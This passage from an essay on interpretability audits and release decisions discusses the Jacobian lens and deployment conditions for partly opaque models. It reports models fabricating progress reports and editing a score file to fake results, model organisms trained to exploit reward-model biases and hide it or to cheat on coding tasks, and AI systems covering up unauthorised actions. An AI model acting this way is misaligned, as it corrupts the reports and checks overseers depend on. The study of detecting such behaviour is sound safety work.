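The Jacobian lens gave auditors clues about other odd behaviour. An auditing agent fed Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. At a position inside the fake results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model classified them as a prompt injection, a text planted to manipulate it. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model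 was writing the false numbers.

In these cases, the auditors already had something strange to explain, but Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens could find a problem that the model's replies did not reveal. They used a model organism that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the reward models that score its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The ordinary logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model, so an auditor who used only that lens would have missed this sign of the objective.

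Nanda finds this result impressive but warns that it may not carry over to ordinary models. Training a model organism on a narrow subject may make it represent that subject all the time, while a naturally arising goal might be harder to detect. The researchers also knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" and "bias" among more ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

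The second model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", even when nothing in the request suggested deception. It showed no such words on requests unrelated to code, so an auditor who tested only everyday conversation would have missed the problem.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

These audits count against the second premise, because the auditors found the hidden objective and the cause of the Russian replies without knowing what every component did. One confirmed problem is enough to stop a release, even if much of the model remains unexplained. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often that kind of audit finds a problem when there is one.

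Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and that the audit raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless models. (These figures are invented.) If the audit detects a share d of real hidden goals, then after a clean result

chance that a goal remains = 0.05 (1 − d) / [0.05 (1 − d) + 0.95 × 0.9]

| Share of hidden goals that the audit detects | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit | Chance of a hidden goal after an alarm |
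|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 99% | 0.06% | 34% |

The last column shows that the audit is useful even with many false alarms, as long as someone investigates each one. The middle column shows that the value of a clean result depends heavily on d. Nobody knows d for a real model, because model organisms are the only models in which researchers know that a hidden goal exists.

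Unreadable mechanisms may leave assurance low. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as does the count Claude uses to decide where to break lines. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* reports that another method, attribution graphs, which trace how features combine to produce an answer, can explain only a minority of prompts.

Adding a second method helps less than it might seem. If two independent audits each miss 20% of hidden goals, together they miss 4%. But Nanda points out that the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders both draw on how the model represents words. If one misses a mechanism, the other may well miss it too, and in the worst case the two together would still miss 20%.

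A developer cannot avoid the second premise by bounding only the average effect of whatever remains unexplained. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what the coding agent does in 99.9% of sessions, and a hidden trigger makes the agent destroy data in one session in a million. The explanation fails in 1,000 sessions per million, and the destructive session could be one of them. To rule out the trigger by this measure alone, the explanation would have to be right in more than 99.9999% of sessions. Ruling out rare and severe harm therefore requires a worst-case bound, like the proofs for tiny transformers, or a method that detects when an unusual mechanism produces a familiar output, and neither yet works for a large language model.

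For some claims, the developer can limit what the unexplained components can do from outside the model. If the software around the coding agent refuses every irreversible command until a person approves it, then no component, readable or not, can delete files directly. The assurance then depends on the software and the person approving commands, and it requires evidence that the agent can't get around the barrier. Lindsey notes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow.

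The second premise is therefore too strong. A developer does not need to know what every important component does, but does need some limit on the harm that the unexplained ones can cause. If that limit has to come from interpretability, the argument from illegibility still has force.

### Unread and unreadable

The third premise is the one that a meaningless projection seems to support, and on that evidence alone it fails. The position signals in GPT-2's name circuit have a function that people can state and test, although no token expresses it. A better method can also turn an unreadable state into words, as the Jacobian lens did with the hidden objective. Such methods are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each and mostly discards the clusters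 that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. (It also filters out tokens that the researchers consider spurious, so anyone using it to judge whether a list is meaningful should check what the filter removed.)

If the results that Tigges and colleagues report for neurons hold more widely, few neurons may turn out to be illegible.

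However, the argument does not require any component to be permanently unexplainable. An auditor has to decide on the day of release, and by then nobody will have stated and tested the function of most components in a large model. If we replace the third premise with this weaker one, the case still fails as long as the other two premises hold.

The largest interpretability teams no longer focus on closing this gap completely. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they work together. Over the past year, it has turned to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's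 team made a similar choice a year earlier. These priorities are reasonable for finding problems, but they make it less likely that developers will soon account for every important component.

Whether an unreadable projection is a defeater depends on the evidence in the case. Suppose the developer projected every component onto the vocabulary, found no words about deleting files and concluded that no component encourages deletion. Head H, whose top tokens are fragments, would defeat that argument, because it affects irreversible commands and projection would never have revealed that effect. But if the evidence about H came from swapping its output between tasks, its projection would not matter.

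### Deploying a partly opaque model

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about a model's mechanisms is valuable but should not be the deciding condition for its release. Hospitals do not need a theory of how surgeons think before letting them operate. They rely on exams and supervised practice, then on monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

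Konrad and colleagues also want approval to cover a particular use instead of a model in general, because AI systems can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In one field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on a harder one it made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Under their proposal, each use has to meet six conditions:

- The approval covers a defined use.
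- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- The organisation using the system monitors it after release.
- A named party is accountable.
- People affected by a decision can get reasons and appeal.
- There are triggers, fixed in advance, for restricting or withdrawing the system.

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not, and the overall result is the lowest of the six:

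result = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

One missing condition therefore blocks approval, however strong the others are. No condition requires anyone to explain a component.

Konrad and colleagues consider the objection that only interpretability can detect a deceptive goal. They agree that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to find one, but argue that this does not make interpretability a general condition for release. In support, they cite a medical study in which a model's internal representations were better at identifying hazards than its answers were, by 53 percentage points. They conclude that understanding a model does not guarantee control over it.

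The objection was that interpretability may be necessary, and this shows only that it is not sufficient. A model that behaved well until it detected an opportunity to misbehave could meet all six conditions at release, unless someone could check every output that mattered. Monitoring and withdrawal work best when mistakes come one at a time and do limited damage, and they help little against a single irreversible act. The comparison with surgeons is also weaker in such cases, because a bad surgeon harms one patient at a time, while every copy of a model has the same fault and may show it on the same day.

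Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers opacity a more serious problem. He argues that it keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical settings, because a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody can fully limit the system's behaviour. Better interpretability could help to limit the range of possible errors. Opacity is not a barrier everywhere, though, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of medical devices that use AI.

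The two positions fit different risks. The conditions that Konrad and colleagues propose suit a system that suggests diagnoses to doctors, who can check each suggestion and report errors. Amodei's demand for a bound is more appropriate where a single failure would be unacceptable and people can't check the system's work before it takes effect. Either position could suit the coding agent, depending on whether its users keep backups.

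### What existing rules ask for

Konrad and colleagues compare their conditions with current rules in several fields. Most of these rules regulate how organisations use a system and what it does to people. The European Union's AI Act requires risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release for high-risk systems. New York City's Local Law 144 bans automated hiring tools unless they have had a recent bias audit, a summary of it is public and candidates have been told about the tool. US road safety regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles.

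American credit law comes closer to requiring an explanation, because lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that this also applied to decisions by black-box algorithms. The bureau later withdrew the circular, but the law still requires reasons. Amodei cites mortgage decisions as a case where opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI. But the applicant needs to know why the lender refused, for instance because of a low income, and not what a neuron does. A lender could gather evidence for such a reason by changing the income on the application and running the model again.

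One criterion in the FDA's guidance on software that supports clinical decisions is whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The doctor may be able to do this without an explanation of the network's components, as with the map of the retina.

Complying with these rules does not guarantee that an approved system meets Konrad and colleagues' conditions. They cite a review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices, of which only 62 had documents containing a prospective study of how the device would perform after release. Fully explaining every neuron in the other 630 would not have supplied the missing study.
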